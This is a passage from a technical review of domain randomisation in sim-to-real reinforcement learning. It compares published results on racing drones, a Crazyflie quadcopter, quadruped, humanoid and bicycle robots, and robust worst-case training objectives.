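The policy receives 20 numbers: the drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, its four propeller speeds, and the position and direction of the gate after next. Three layers of 64 neurons turn these into four motor commands, with no conventional controller in between. The inputs do not identify the drone's physical parameters, and the network has no memory. Training ran for 100 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of simulated flight.

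The team trained four specialist policies for each drone. They multiplied each parameter by a random factor between $1-p$ and $1+p$, with $p$ set to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent, depending on the policy. They also trained one general policy for both drones, with parameter ranges wide enough to include them. For example, its thrust parameter ranges from 10 to 30, and the actual values are 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch drone.

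In the real flights, an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and the network ran on the drone's own flight controller 1,000 times a second. At high speed, vibration from the propellers pushed the drone's accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The team solved this by mounting the flight controller on soft gel pads, and every policy then flew with the pads in place.

### Results in simulation and in flight

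The simulated test used each drone's nominal model, with 1,000 runs per policy.

| Policy | 5-inch gates | 5-inch reward | 5-inch crashes | 3-inch gates | 3-inch reward | 3-inch crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 99.4 | 2.0% | 46 | 78.6 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 55 | 92.8 | 1.5% | 46 | 77.6 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 58 | 88.3 | 0.3% | 43 | 69.0 | 0.0% |
| 30% | 49 | 74.0 | 0.1% | 41 | 60.0 | 0.0% |
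| General | 52 | 76.8 | 1.2% | 40 | 64.7 | 5.4% |

Reward and crash rate both fall with more randomisation, as hedging predicts. The specialists crash in at least 99.8 per cent of runs on the other drone. Even with 30 per cent randomisation, the two drones' thrust ranges don't overlap, because the 3-inch drone's thrust parameter reaches at most 18.6 and the 5-inch drone's never goes below 19.0.

The team then tested every policy in three 12-second flights on its real drone, and replayed each flight in the nominal simulator from the same starting conditions. The next table averages the three flights. The last column gives the distance the real drone flew per gate, which is the mean speed times 12 seconds, divided by the number of gates.

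| Drone and policy | Real speed (m/s) | Replay speed (m/s) | Real gates | Replay gates | Real reward | Metres per gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-inch, 0% | 7.3 | 11.3 | 8–13 | 59–60 | 13.0 | – |
| 5-inch, 10% | 8.7 | 10.5 | 46–47 | 58 | 72.2 | 2.24 |
| 5-inch, 20% | 8.1 | 10.0 | 48–49 | 58 | 71.3 | 2.02 |
| 5-inch, 30% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 41–42 | 48 | 62.9 | 2.02 |
| 5-inch, general | 7.8 | 9.1 | 46 | 53 | 61.1 | 2.04 |
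| 3-inch, 0% | 6.5 | 8.8 | 5–7 | 46 | 8.1 | – |
| 3-inch, 10% | 7.1 | 8.5 | 38–39 | 46 | 59.7 | 2.20 |
| 3-inch, 20% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 35–36 | 43 | 55.6 | 2.22 |
| 3-inch, 30% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 37 | 41 | 53.6 | 2.06 |
| 3-inch, general | 6.4 | 8.6 | 31 | 42 | 49.3 | 2.46 |

The policies trained without randomisation fail on both real drones, and 10 per cent randomisation is enough to fix that. The team tested nothing between 0 and 10 per cent, so the fastest policy that works on a real drone may be one trained with less than 10 per cent.

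Real speed falls on both drones as randomisation rises from 10 to 30 per cent. But every randomised policy also flies 7 to 26 per cent slower in reality than in its own replay, and hedging can't explain this loss because the replay uses the same network. The likely causes are forces the model leaves out and errors in its parameters. Among the 5-inch specialists, speed drops from replay to reality by 18 per cent at 10 per cent randomisation, 19 per cent at 20 and 13 per cent at 30.

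The three flights of each randomised policy gave similar results, even though the battery went from full to nearly empty across them. In one of the larger declines, the 3-inch drone's mean speed with the 20 per cent policy fell from 6.61 to 6.49 metres per second. This consistency is good evidence about each trained network but weaker evidence about each level of randomisation, because the results cover only one network per level and a second training run could have produced a somewhat faster or slower one. All the flights also used the same track.

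### Faster policies fly wider lines

On the 5-inch drone, the 10 per cent policy earned more reward than the 20 per cent policy but passed fewer gates, because it took a longer route. It flew 6 per cent faster but covered 2.24 metres per gate, 11 per cent more than the 20 per cent policy's 2.02 metres (last column of the table).

The same thing happens on the 3-inch drone between the 20 and 30 per cent policies. The 30 per cent policy is 3 per cent slower, but its route is 7 per cent shorter, and it passes 37 gates compared with 35 or 36 for the 20 per cent policy.

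In the replays, the 5-inch drone's distance per gate rises as randomisation falls, from 2.00 metres at 30 per cent to 2.07, 2.18 and finally 2.29 metres with none. The distances for the 3-inch drone are nearly the same. The increase is partly due to physics, because thrust limits a drone's sideways acceleration and a faster drone therefore has to turn more widely.

Mean speed therefore overstates how much randomisation harms racing performance. In the 5-inch replays, going from 0 to 20 per cent randomisation lowers speed by 12 per cent but lowers the number of gates passed, which a race organiser would count, by only 2 per cent. At 30 per cent both losses are large, with 29 per cent less speed and 19 per cent fewer gates.

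### How much time the reward costs

The 10 per cent policy could earn more reward while passing fewer gates because the reward doesn't measure the number of gates passed. To find out how much this matters, Ferede and colleagues computed the fastest possible lap for the 5-inch model using optimal control, a numerical method that plans the best manoeuvre for a known model. That lap took 1.07 seconds, while their fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 seconds in reality.

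Forcing the optimal trajectory through the centre of every gate raised its lap time to 1.53 seconds, close to that of the learned policies. So 0.46 seconds of the gap between the learned and optimal lap times comes from flying through the middle of the gates instead of cutting past their edges. Imperfect learning explains at most the remaining 0.07 seconds, and some of that is probably due to drag, which the optimal-control calculation ignores.

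A policy that passes 59 gates in 12 seconds and laps in 1.6 seconds must pass about eight gates per lap, presumably because it goes through the gate at the crossing of the eight twice. On that basis, the simulated lap takes about 1.62 seconds without randomisation, 1.66 seconds at 20 per cent and 2.0 seconds at 30 per cent. Randomisation thus adds a few hundredths of a second at 20 per cent and nearly 0.4 seconds at 30 per cent, both less than keeping to the gate centres adds. Keeping to the centres also can't be a hedge against unknown parameters, since the unrandomised policy, which had none to hedge against, needed 1.6 seconds too.

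The formula for the reward shows why the policies stay near the centres. Between two gates the progress terms cancel in pairs, and only the end points are left. If the drone passes one gate at point $a$ and the next gate, centred on $g$, at point $b$, it earns

$$\lVert a-g\rVert - \lVert b-g\rVert$$

before the small deduction for spinning. Passing a gate 0.6 metres from its centre therefore loses 0.6 points. If the gates are about 2 metres apart, as the flight data suggest, that is 30 per cent of what the gate is worth. The policy would have to pass 43 per cent more gates to make up for it. The optimal lap past the gate edges is faster than the one through the centres by just this much, since 1.53 divided by 1.07 is 1.43. Even flawless corner-cutting would roughly break even, and it brings a higher risk of missing a gate, which ends the episode.

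Ferede and colleagues conclude that a tight track needs a reward with an adjustable balance between risk and speed, so that the drone flies closer to the edges. Removing the progress term alone doesn't achieve this. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small quadcopters with a sparse reward, which gave points only for passing gates and finishing laps, plus minor penalties. They consider the progress reward too restrictive, partly because any detour lowers it. With obstacles on the track, their progress-trained policies never completed a run, while a drone trained alone with the sparse reward completed 98 per cent of its runs on one track and none on a harder one. But on an open track, a drone trained alone was slower with the sparse reward, lapping in 5.29 seconds against 4.76 seconds with the progress reward.

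Without obstacles, the sparse reward did better than the progress reward only when two drones trained by racing each other. Policies trained this way won all 50 simulated races against the progress-trained policy on one open track, and 42 of 50 on a harder one. They also lost less speed between simulation and the real drone, 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76 for the progress-trained policy. Both were trained in the same simulator with the same randomisation. The reward can therefore also change the size of the reality gap, so a comparison of randomisation levels under one reward, like the one from Delft, may not hold under another.

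### A general policy that outpaces a specialist

The general policy was trained on far wider randomisation ranges than any specialist, yet on the 5-inch drone it passed 46 gates in each real flight, against 41 or 42 for the 30 per cent specialist, and was 12 per cent faster. The width of the ranges therefore can't be all that matters, or the general policy should have been the slowest.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training vary the motors differently, though Ferede and colleagues did not test this. For the specialists, they write that "each parameter" gets its own random factor, so one motor can be 30 per cent too strong while its neighbour is 30 per cent too weak. For the general policy, a single random value between 200 and 800 sets the roll strength of all four motors, and each motor deviates from it by at most 50. Pitch works in the same way, and in yaw the four motors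 are always identical. *MonoRace* (2026) supports the literal reading of "each parameter", since it states that all but one of the group's later racing networks were trained with every parameter drawn independently.

When all four motors of the 5-inch drone run at full speed, their roll effects cancel if the drone is balanced. Any mismatch leaves a residual roll acceleration that the policy cannot predict. A uniform range with half-width $h$ has a variance of $h^2/3$, and the variances of the four motors add.

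| Training | Typical unpredictable roll (standard deviation, rad/s²) |
|---|---|
| 10% specialist | 82 |
| 20% specialist | 164 |
| 30% specialist | 246 |
| General policy | 58 |

By this measure the general policy faced less uncertainty than even the 10 per cent specialist. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because the policy has no memory. If all the motors are weaker than expected, the drone turns sluggishly, but the policy can measure the rotation and respond to it. A lopsided drone keeps drifting to one side, and a policy that reacts only to the current state cannot store a correction for that. The steady error that remains is a good reason to slow down and leave room at the gates.

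The 3-inch results fit too. That drone's roll parameters range from 479 for one motor to 650 for another, a spread of 171. The general policy trained only on drones whose motors differ by 100 or less, so the real 3-inch drone is outside its training range. The 5-inch drone is just inside, with a spread of 92 in pitch. The general policy does badly on the 3-inch drone, where it passed 31 gates in reality, fewer than any of the randomised specialists, and flew 2.46 metres per gate.

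There is reason for caution about the general policy's performance on the 5-inch drone. Its reward in real flight was slightly lower than the 30 per cent specialist's (61.1 against 62.9), and it crashed in 1.2 per cent of the 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 0.1 per cent for the specialist. Each policy was trained only once, so some of the four-gate advantage could be luck. Training a new 30 per cent specialist whose motors vary together would be an easy way to check.

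### Extra inputs that made no difference

A policy that could work out which drone it was flying wouldn't need to hedge, as the guessing games and linear systems showed. To get this benefit, Ferede and colleagues tried giving the network its last one, two or three actions or states, either consecutive or spaced a tenth of a second apart. They also tried giving it the true parameters of the simulated drone, exactly or with 10 or 20 per cent noise. In 1,000 test runs of each version, none was clearly better than the network without extra inputs.

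The result for the true parameters is odd because a network can learn to ignore an input, so the best possible policy with the parameters is at least as good as the best one without them. The general policy also had room to improve, since it scored 77 on the nominal 5-inch drone and the unrandomised specialist, a network of the same size, scored 99. A policy that received the exact parameters could in principle have matched the specialist on every drone.

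So the problem was probably in the learning. Ferede and colleagues suggest longer training, better-tuned training settings or another way of representing the parameters. Network size may also have contributed, because they chose three layers of 64 neurons as the best design before they added any inputs. A network that adjusts its flying to each drone has more to represent than one that flies them all the same way. The past states and actions also went back only 0.3 seconds at most.

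The same group later got memory to work in a different design. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The policy estimates the drone's maximum motor speed during flight and alters its path as the battery drains.

### Too little and too much on a hovering Crazyflie

The Delft experiment measured speed, whereas Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) tested precision on a much smaller drone. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, they built a simulator for a 44-gram research quadcopter and trained a network to hold a fixed position by commanding the motors directly. At their standard setting, they varied mass by 10 per cent and inertia, motor response, thrust and torque by 20 per cent. They also shifted the centre of gravity by up to a centimetre and tilted the attitude measurement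 by up to 15 degrees. They then scaled all these ranges together by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 and had the real drone hover.

| Controller | Mean distance from target (mm) | Variation of motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no randomisation | 285 | 0.020 |
| Network, half the standard ranges | 100 | 0.025 |
| Network, standard ranges | 43 | 0.020 |
| Network, 1.5 times the standard ranges | 71 | 0.055 |
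| PID controller | 28 | 0.023 |
| Mellinger controller | 55 | 0.039 |

The last two rows are conventional controllers that come with the drone, with their default settings. The error is smallest at the standard randomisation ranges and grows when they are narrowed or widened. Too little randomisation did more harm here than too much, with a larger error at half the standard ranges than at one and a half times.

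With little or no randomisation, the drone stayed level and stable but hovered at the wrong height. Gräfe and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the model's mass and thrust. If the real motors are slightly weaker than the simulated ones, the command that should keep the drone hovering lets it sink until the height error is large enough for the network to command more thrust. They suggest that adding a constant offset to the motor commands might solve the problem without randomisation.

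With too much randomisation, the motor commands vary almost three times as much as at the standard setting. The randomised controller in the drifting system similarly used more control effort than the specialist.

Gräfe and colleagues recommend varying mass, inertia, the motor model, and thrust and torque by 10 to 20 per cent. They think less variation, or even none, may be enough for a controller that only has to hold the drone's attitude. The ranges in their most accurate setting match this advice. They did not retune the reward for each level, so retuning might reduce the error at the extremes.

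An earlier study, *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy* (2024), used a brushed-motor version of the same drone and found no benefit from randomisation when the model was accurate. Chen, Yu and colleagues varied one parameter at a time and flew the real drone around a figure of eight at up to about 1.6 metres per second. They also trained policies on a deliberately wrong model, with one parameter set 30 per cent too high. The policy trained on the accurate model without randomisation had an error of 2.8 centimetres.

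| Parameter | Accurate, ±10% | Accurate, ±30% | 30% too high, no randomisation | 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

When a parameter's value was accurate, randomising around it worsened tracking at every range, and the wider range worsened it more. Randomisation compensated for an error in only one case, when the thrust coefficient was wrong. It did not compensate for a wrong mass, even though a 30 per cent range around the wrong value includes the true one. Chen and colleagues therefore advise measuring parameters where possible, especially mass and inertia, and randomising only sensitive ones that are hard to measure.

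Differences of about a centimetre in that table deserve little weight. In the thrust row, a policy trained around the wrong value beats one trained with the same range around the right value, 3.5 centimetres to 5.0, which is hard to explain except by chance in training. For each setting, Chen and colleagues flew one network chosen at random from three.

The two Crazyflie studies disagree most about the unrandomised policy, which was the best in Chen and colleagues' study and by far the worst in Gräfe and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured error. Chen and colleagues counted only horizontal error, so their measure would have missed most of the error in Gräfe and colleagues' unrandomised network, which was mainly in height.

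## Ground robots and the choice of what to randomise

The two Crazyflie studies reach different conclusions about whether a drone needs randomised training. A similar disagreement arose in 2020 over Unitree's four-legged Laikago robot. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues had found that policies trained in simulation did not work on it directly and needed further adaptation on the real robot. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained the same kinds of gait without randomising the robot's dynamics, and their policies walked on the real Laikago with no adaptation. When they did randomise the dynamics, the robot became slower.

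Unlike the Delft drones, the Laikago worked with both kinds of policy, so the speed lost to randomisation can be measured on the real machine.

### A quadruped that walked without randomisation

Xie and colleagues gave the policy a rough reference gait, with a target angle for every joint at every moment, and let it add corrections. A motor controller pulls each joint towards its corrected target like a spring, and the motor gain, 40 by default, is the spring's stiffness. The reward measures how closely the robot follows the reference gait. The network has two layers of 128 neurons and no memory. Most of the tests concern trotting, in which diagonal pairs of legs swing together, and pacing, in which the two legs on each side do.

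For the randomised versions, the simulator varied mass by up to 20 per cent and inertia by up to 50 per cent, shifted motor gain by up to 20, and delayed commands by up to 20 milliseconds.

To measure robustness, they made one condition harder at a time until the robot fell. The five conditions were extra mass on the body, a weaker motor gain (a stand-in for friction in the motors), a longer delay, a steady sideways push and a steeper slope. A policy passed if it stayed upright for ten seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed.

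Without randomisation, the trot withstood 9 kilograms of extra mass and a delay of 17 milliseconds in simulation, and 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds on the real robot. Agreement was worse on slopes, where the real robot could climb only 4 degrees, against 11 in simulation. But the modelling errors the policy had to handle were small. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the robot's delay is typically under 4 milliseconds.

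With randomisation, the robot's top trotting speed was 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which the policy lost performance and gained a tolerance the robot did not need. In other policies they trained with the same randomisation ranges, the longest survivable delay rose to about 40 milliseconds, ten times what the robot requires, while most other kinds of robustness fell.

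The drifting system shows why tolerating delay can weaken a controller in other ways. With $a=1.2$ and no delay, any gain $K$ between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps the errors from growing. The upper limit drops to 1 if the controller acts on a measurement one step old, and to 0.57 if the measurement is two steps old, because a strong correction that arrives late pushes $x$ past zero. A controller that must stay stable under long delays therefore has to correct gently. A steady push of size $d$ moves $x$ to $d/(K-0.2)$, so the same push moves $x$ 2.7 times as far at a gain of 0.5 as at a gain of 1.

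The Laikago experiment doesn't isolate this cause, though. Training for the randomised trot varied four parameters at once, and Xie and colleagues report only the trot's top speed. The 40-millisecond figures come from policies with a different design, none of which worked on the real robot.

### Faults that randomisation did not repair

Those other policies imitated two of Peng and colleagues' design choices. One pacing policy received no estimate of the body's velocity, and one trotting policy had a motor gain of 160, four times the default. Xie and colleagues trained three networks of each kind, with and without randomisation. The table gives the worst condition each kind survived in simulation, averaged over the three networks, with the spread where it is large. In the motor gain column, lower is better.

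| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Motor gain | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Slope up / down (degrees) | Worked on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default design | 20 ± 3 | 23 | 17 | 43 | 13 / 11 | yes |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 | 24 | 12 | 22 | 4 / 7 | no |
| The same, randomised | 9 ± 4 | 30 | 38 | 13 ± 5 | 4 / 9 | no |
| Trot, default design | 9 ± 3 | 27 | 17 | 50 ± 7 | 11 / 6 | yes |
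| Trot, stiff motors | 18 ± 12 | – | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 / 5 | no |
| The same, randomised | 8 | – | 41 | 12 ± 8 | 12 / 1 | no |

Neither design worked on the real robot, even with randomisation. Without a velocity estimate, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over sideways. Training it with sideways pushes did not help, because it still had no velocity estimate. The stiff trot was sensitive to step timing. When a foot reached the ground later than expected, the robot sometimes kicked it backwards. With the softer gain, the joints give way a little, so a mistimed step matters less.

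The randomised versions did worse on most tests, even for some properties varied in training. The randomised pace carried half as much extra mass as the unrandomised one. It also fell when the motor gain dropped below 30, although its training included gains down to 20. Only the delay results clearly improved. Some of the other differences are hard to trust because each row has only three networks and results can vary widely, as with the stiff trot's 18 ± 12 kilograms.

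A policy that fails inside its training range may have sacrificed performance in the hardest cases, as the cornering car did at plus or minus 60 per cent, or it may not have learned well enough. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) supports the second possibility. Broader randomisation lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task, even though it covered the test conditions. The proposed explanation is that a wide range makes the problem harder to learn and gives the policy less experience of any one part of it.

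Xie and colleagues also found a case where randomisation worked well. They trained a policy with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, and the longest delay it could survive rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the real robot. They report no top speed for this policy, so it is unknown whether the extra tolerance made it slower.

### How wide a range for a humanoid

The Laikago experiment compared training with and without randomisation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three widths of randomisation range on TOCABI, a robot that is harder to control, and the middle width gave the smallest speed error. TOCABI is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its joints have 100-to-1 gears, which make the torque that reaches the leg hard to predict.

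| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass and ground friction | ±20% | ±40% | ±60% |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Command delay | up to 5 ms | up to 10 ms | up to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The researchers trained in one simulator and tested in another, so even the "nominal" test contained a small reality gap. That probably explains why the narrow range did worst. They attribute the larger error with the wide range to conservative behaviour. Because they widened all the ranges together, the experiment can't show which parameter caused the change. The errors in sideways and turning speed hardly changed.

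The exact figures, including the 0.06 difference between the reference and wide ranges, may also depend on the test. In another test at nominal settings, the policy trained with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 metres per second when the command was 0.8. That shortfall of 0.38 is nearly twice the 0.201 in the table, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

### Disturbing the joints instead of the parameters

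The same researchers propose a way to avoid choosing parameters one by one. Changing a parameter in a simulator has the same effect as leaving the robot nominal and adding some torque at its joints. A leg that is heavier than expected, for example, moves like the nominal leg with an extra torque opposing its acceleration. In symbols,

$$\tau_{\text{nominal}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s;p)$$

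The left side is the total torque that the nominal robot would need to move in the same way, given its inertia, gravity, ground contact and velocity-dependent forces. On the right, $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ is the motor torque, and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ is the combined effect of the randomised parameters $p$ on the torque when the robot is in state $s$. Ordinary randomisation can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's formulas allow. For example, if the simulator does not model springy joints, no choice of parameter ranges will prepare the policy for them.

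Their method replaces $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ with the output of a small, untrained neural network whose weights the simulator draws at random at the start of each episode. The network takes the robot's state as input and returns torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. It returns zero when its inputs are zero, on the assumption that the model is most accurate for a robot at rest. Only half of the simulated robots receive these disturbances. The policy also trains with random delays, but not with random masses or friction.

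| Simulated test | Ordinary randomisation | Random network torques |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forward speed, nominal (m/s) | 0.201 | 0.134 |
| Success rate within the ordinary training ranges | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Success rate with ranges 10% wider | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Speed with unmodelled springs in the joints (command 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground with altered feet | all three networks fell within 6 s | none fell in 60 s |

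The policy trained with random network torques did better than the one trained with ordinary randomisation, even across the parameter ranges that only the ordinary policy had trained on. On a laboratory floor, the real robot walked about equally well with both. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, with altered feet and extra batteries, it fell with every network trained with ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every network trained with random network torques.

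Here robustness did not reduce nominal performance, possibly because half of the simulated robots received no disturbance, so the policy spent half its training on the nominal model. An older method in the same comparison, which injects simpler random forces into half of the robots, also tracked forward speed better than ordinary randomisation (0.145). However, it was much less robust within the training ranges, with a success rate of 82.3 per cent. The undisturbed half may therefore explain the nominal accuracy, while the variety of the torques may explain the robustness. Testing ordinary randomisation with half the robots left nominal would help to settle this, but nobody did so. The designer still has to set a range, here the 50 newton-metres and 80 newtons.

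### A bicycle robot that was no faster without randomisation

Hedging does not always make a policy slower. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where removing randomisation did not make a policy faster in its own simulator. The robot balances on two wheels, steers with its front fork and can jump. It covered a mountain-bike trail in Zurich in six separate runs, at an average of 3.26 metres per second. Its policy was trained on 46 kilometres of simulated trails, with random ground friction, mass, centre of gravity and pushes.

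To see what randomisation did, they trained one policy with it and one without, then tested both with randomisation switched off, using 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels.

| Trail difficulty | Survival, randomised | Survival, unrandomised | Speed, randomised (m/s) | Speed, unrandomised (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% | 2.74 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 93% | 97% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
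| 2 | 92% | 97% | 2.72 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 86% | 94% | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

Jenelten and colleagues summarise this as slightly lower speed with comparable survival. The speed gap, about 4 per cent on average, comes mostly from the easiest trails and disappears on the hardest two. But survival differed on the hardest trails, where 22 per cent of the randomised robots fell, compared with 12 per cent of the unrandomised ones. Randomisation may therefore have worsened performance at nominal settings by causing more falls rather than by reducing speed.

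Each policy came from a single training run with one fixed seed. Testing on 4,000 robots measures each network's survival rate to within about a percentage point, but it doesn't show how much a second network trained the same way would differ. The returns of Haridevan and colleagues' five identically trained hovering policies had a standard deviation of 7 per cent, so a 4 per cent difference in speed could easily be chance. The survival gap looks more reliable because it widens steadily with difficulty, but it comes from the same two networks.

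The comparison also changed more than the physics, because switching off randomisation removed the sensor noise and the random forward speed at the start of each episode. Jenelten and colleagues say that this starting speed lets the robots discover stable riding almost at once. Training lasted 3,000 iterations instead of the usual 16,000, so the unrandomised policy may have been further from convergence.

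*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) shows how much random starting states can matter when a car learns to drift round a figure of eight. Removing them from training cut the success rate in simulation from 75 to 46 per cent. Removing the random disturbances raised it to 80 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance over 100 trials. Yet only the policy trained with the full set of randomisations worked on the real car.

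Without randomisation, the bicycle robot also failed on hardware, vibrating strongly and falling at once. With randomisation, it still fell 67 times on the real trail. Twenty of those falls were wheel slips, even though training included friction coefficients as low as 0.5. Others involved roots and thin trunks too narrow for the robot's map, or tall grass that looked like a wall. Jenelten and colleagues conclude that gaps in perception limited the policy more than the dynamics did, much as the missing velocity estimate had limited the Laikago.

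### Testing before randomising

Xie and colleagues recommend finding out in simulation which errors a policy cannot tolerate, and randomising only those. The engineer chooses the sensors and motor gains, trains without randomisation, and worsens one parameter at a time until the policy fails. The engineer then compares each breaking point with how far the real robot's value could plausibly be from the simulated one. The Laikago's policy fails at a delay of 17 milliseconds and the real delay is under 4 milliseconds, so there is no reason to randomise the delay. The Minitaur, another quadruped, has a significant delay in its control loop, and engineers did have to randomise that delay.

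A parameter is worth randomising only if it both matters to the policy and is uncertain. Delay on the Laikago matters but is not uncertain, and Fujinami and colleagues' bound suggests that randomising such sensitive parameters reduces performance more than randomising others.

The parameters worth randomising differ from robot to robot. On Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) identifies joint friction and motor delay as the two indispensable ones. Jenelten and colleagues found no clear benefit from randomising motor gains on their bicycle. They randomised fewer parameters over wider ranges than an earlier project on the same machine, partly because this was easier to tune. Measuring a parameter well can remove the need to randomise it. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), quadrupeds walked with no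 dynamics randomisation after engineers had fitted a small set of joint parameters.

Broad randomisation is a poor substitute for a correct model. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) reports tests of it on legs whose motors drive the joints through linkages. When the robot walked in circles, randomising the linkage parameters widened the gap between simulated and real speed compared with not randomising them. When the robot pitched its body in place, randomisation reduced the error in ground forces, but less than a better model of the linkage did.

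Sensitivity tests can miss important parameters because they vary only what the simulator contains. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a six-legged, 32-kilogram robot with the usual randomised motor properties. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. They then trained a neural network on recordings of the real motors and used it in the simulator. The robot walked on flat ground but failed on stairs. They then measured the joints and found unusually high static friction, the force that a joint must overcome before it starts to move. Their original list of randomised parameters had left it out, and adding it solved the problem.

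Testing parameters one at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Lee warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, and recommends ranges that respect the dependencies between parameters. For instance, a robot with a heavier body normally has more inertia. This problem may have affected the Delft specialists, whose four motors varied independently.

The parameters that need randomising can change when the same robot has to perform harder tasks. *Barkour* (2023), which introduces an obstacle course for quadrupeds, reports that a standard set of randomised parameters worked well at speeds below 1 metre per second. The same set left a notable reality gap for jumps and slopes at more than 2 metres per second, so the researchers also had to randomise torso inertia, motor behaviour and static friction. The Laikago's top speed was 1.1 metres per second, and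 Xie and colleagues expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

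## Simulated robots trained for the average case and for the worst case

The training objective determines how heavily a bad result in one simulator counts against good results in the others. Ordinary randomised training maximises the average reward across simulators, which can still produce a cautious policy when crashes carry a large penalty, as the cornering car showed. Other objectives give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly. Most comparisons between these objectives use simulated robots, whose mass or friction an engineer can easily change.

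### From the average to the worst case

As before, $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in simulator $\xi$, and $p$ is the distribution over simulators, so the ordinary average return is $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$.

A more cautious designer can average over only the worst results. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which banks also use to measure large losses:

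$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\;\middle|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\alpha(\pi)\right]$$

Here $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the return that the policy stays at or below in a fraction $\alpha$ of the simulators. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average return. EPOpt, which Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates CVaR by running the policy in a batch of random simulators and learning only from the worst episodes. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it discards nine in ten episodes, so it learns from far less data for the same amount of simulation.

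The worst-case objective ignores how likely each simulator is and considers only the set $\Xi$ of possible ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi)$$

Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators and three policies, with invented returns.

| Policy | Returns in the ten simulators | Average | Average of the worst two | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 in nine, 0 in one | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
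| Moderate | 9 in eight, 8 in one, 4 in one | 8.4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 in all ten | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The best policy for the average case differs from the best policy for the worst case. The slow policy is best for the worst case because its return is one point higher in one simulator, although its average return is almost 50% lower.

The theory of worst-case training uses robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process is a list of states and actions, with a reward for each action and a probability of each next state. The robust version replaces the probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones:

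$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P)$$

Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard for a general set of possible transition probabilities, so nobody expects an efficient method to work in every case. Theorists therefore usually assume rectangularity, which lets an imaginary opponent choose the probabilities separately in each state, so that they can solve the problem one step at a time. This makes the opponent unrealistically strong, since it could make a robot heavy when it climbs and light when it brakes, although a real robot has one mass. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) accordingly describe domain randomisation, which fixes the dynamics for a whole episode, as the weaker kind of uncertainty.

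The choice of set also determines whether memory helps. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one leads to a reward and which leads to nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and earns 2.37 in the worst case. A policy that remembers the first result earns 4.29. If the set also includes an environment that responds at random every time, past results in that environment don't help predict later ones, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

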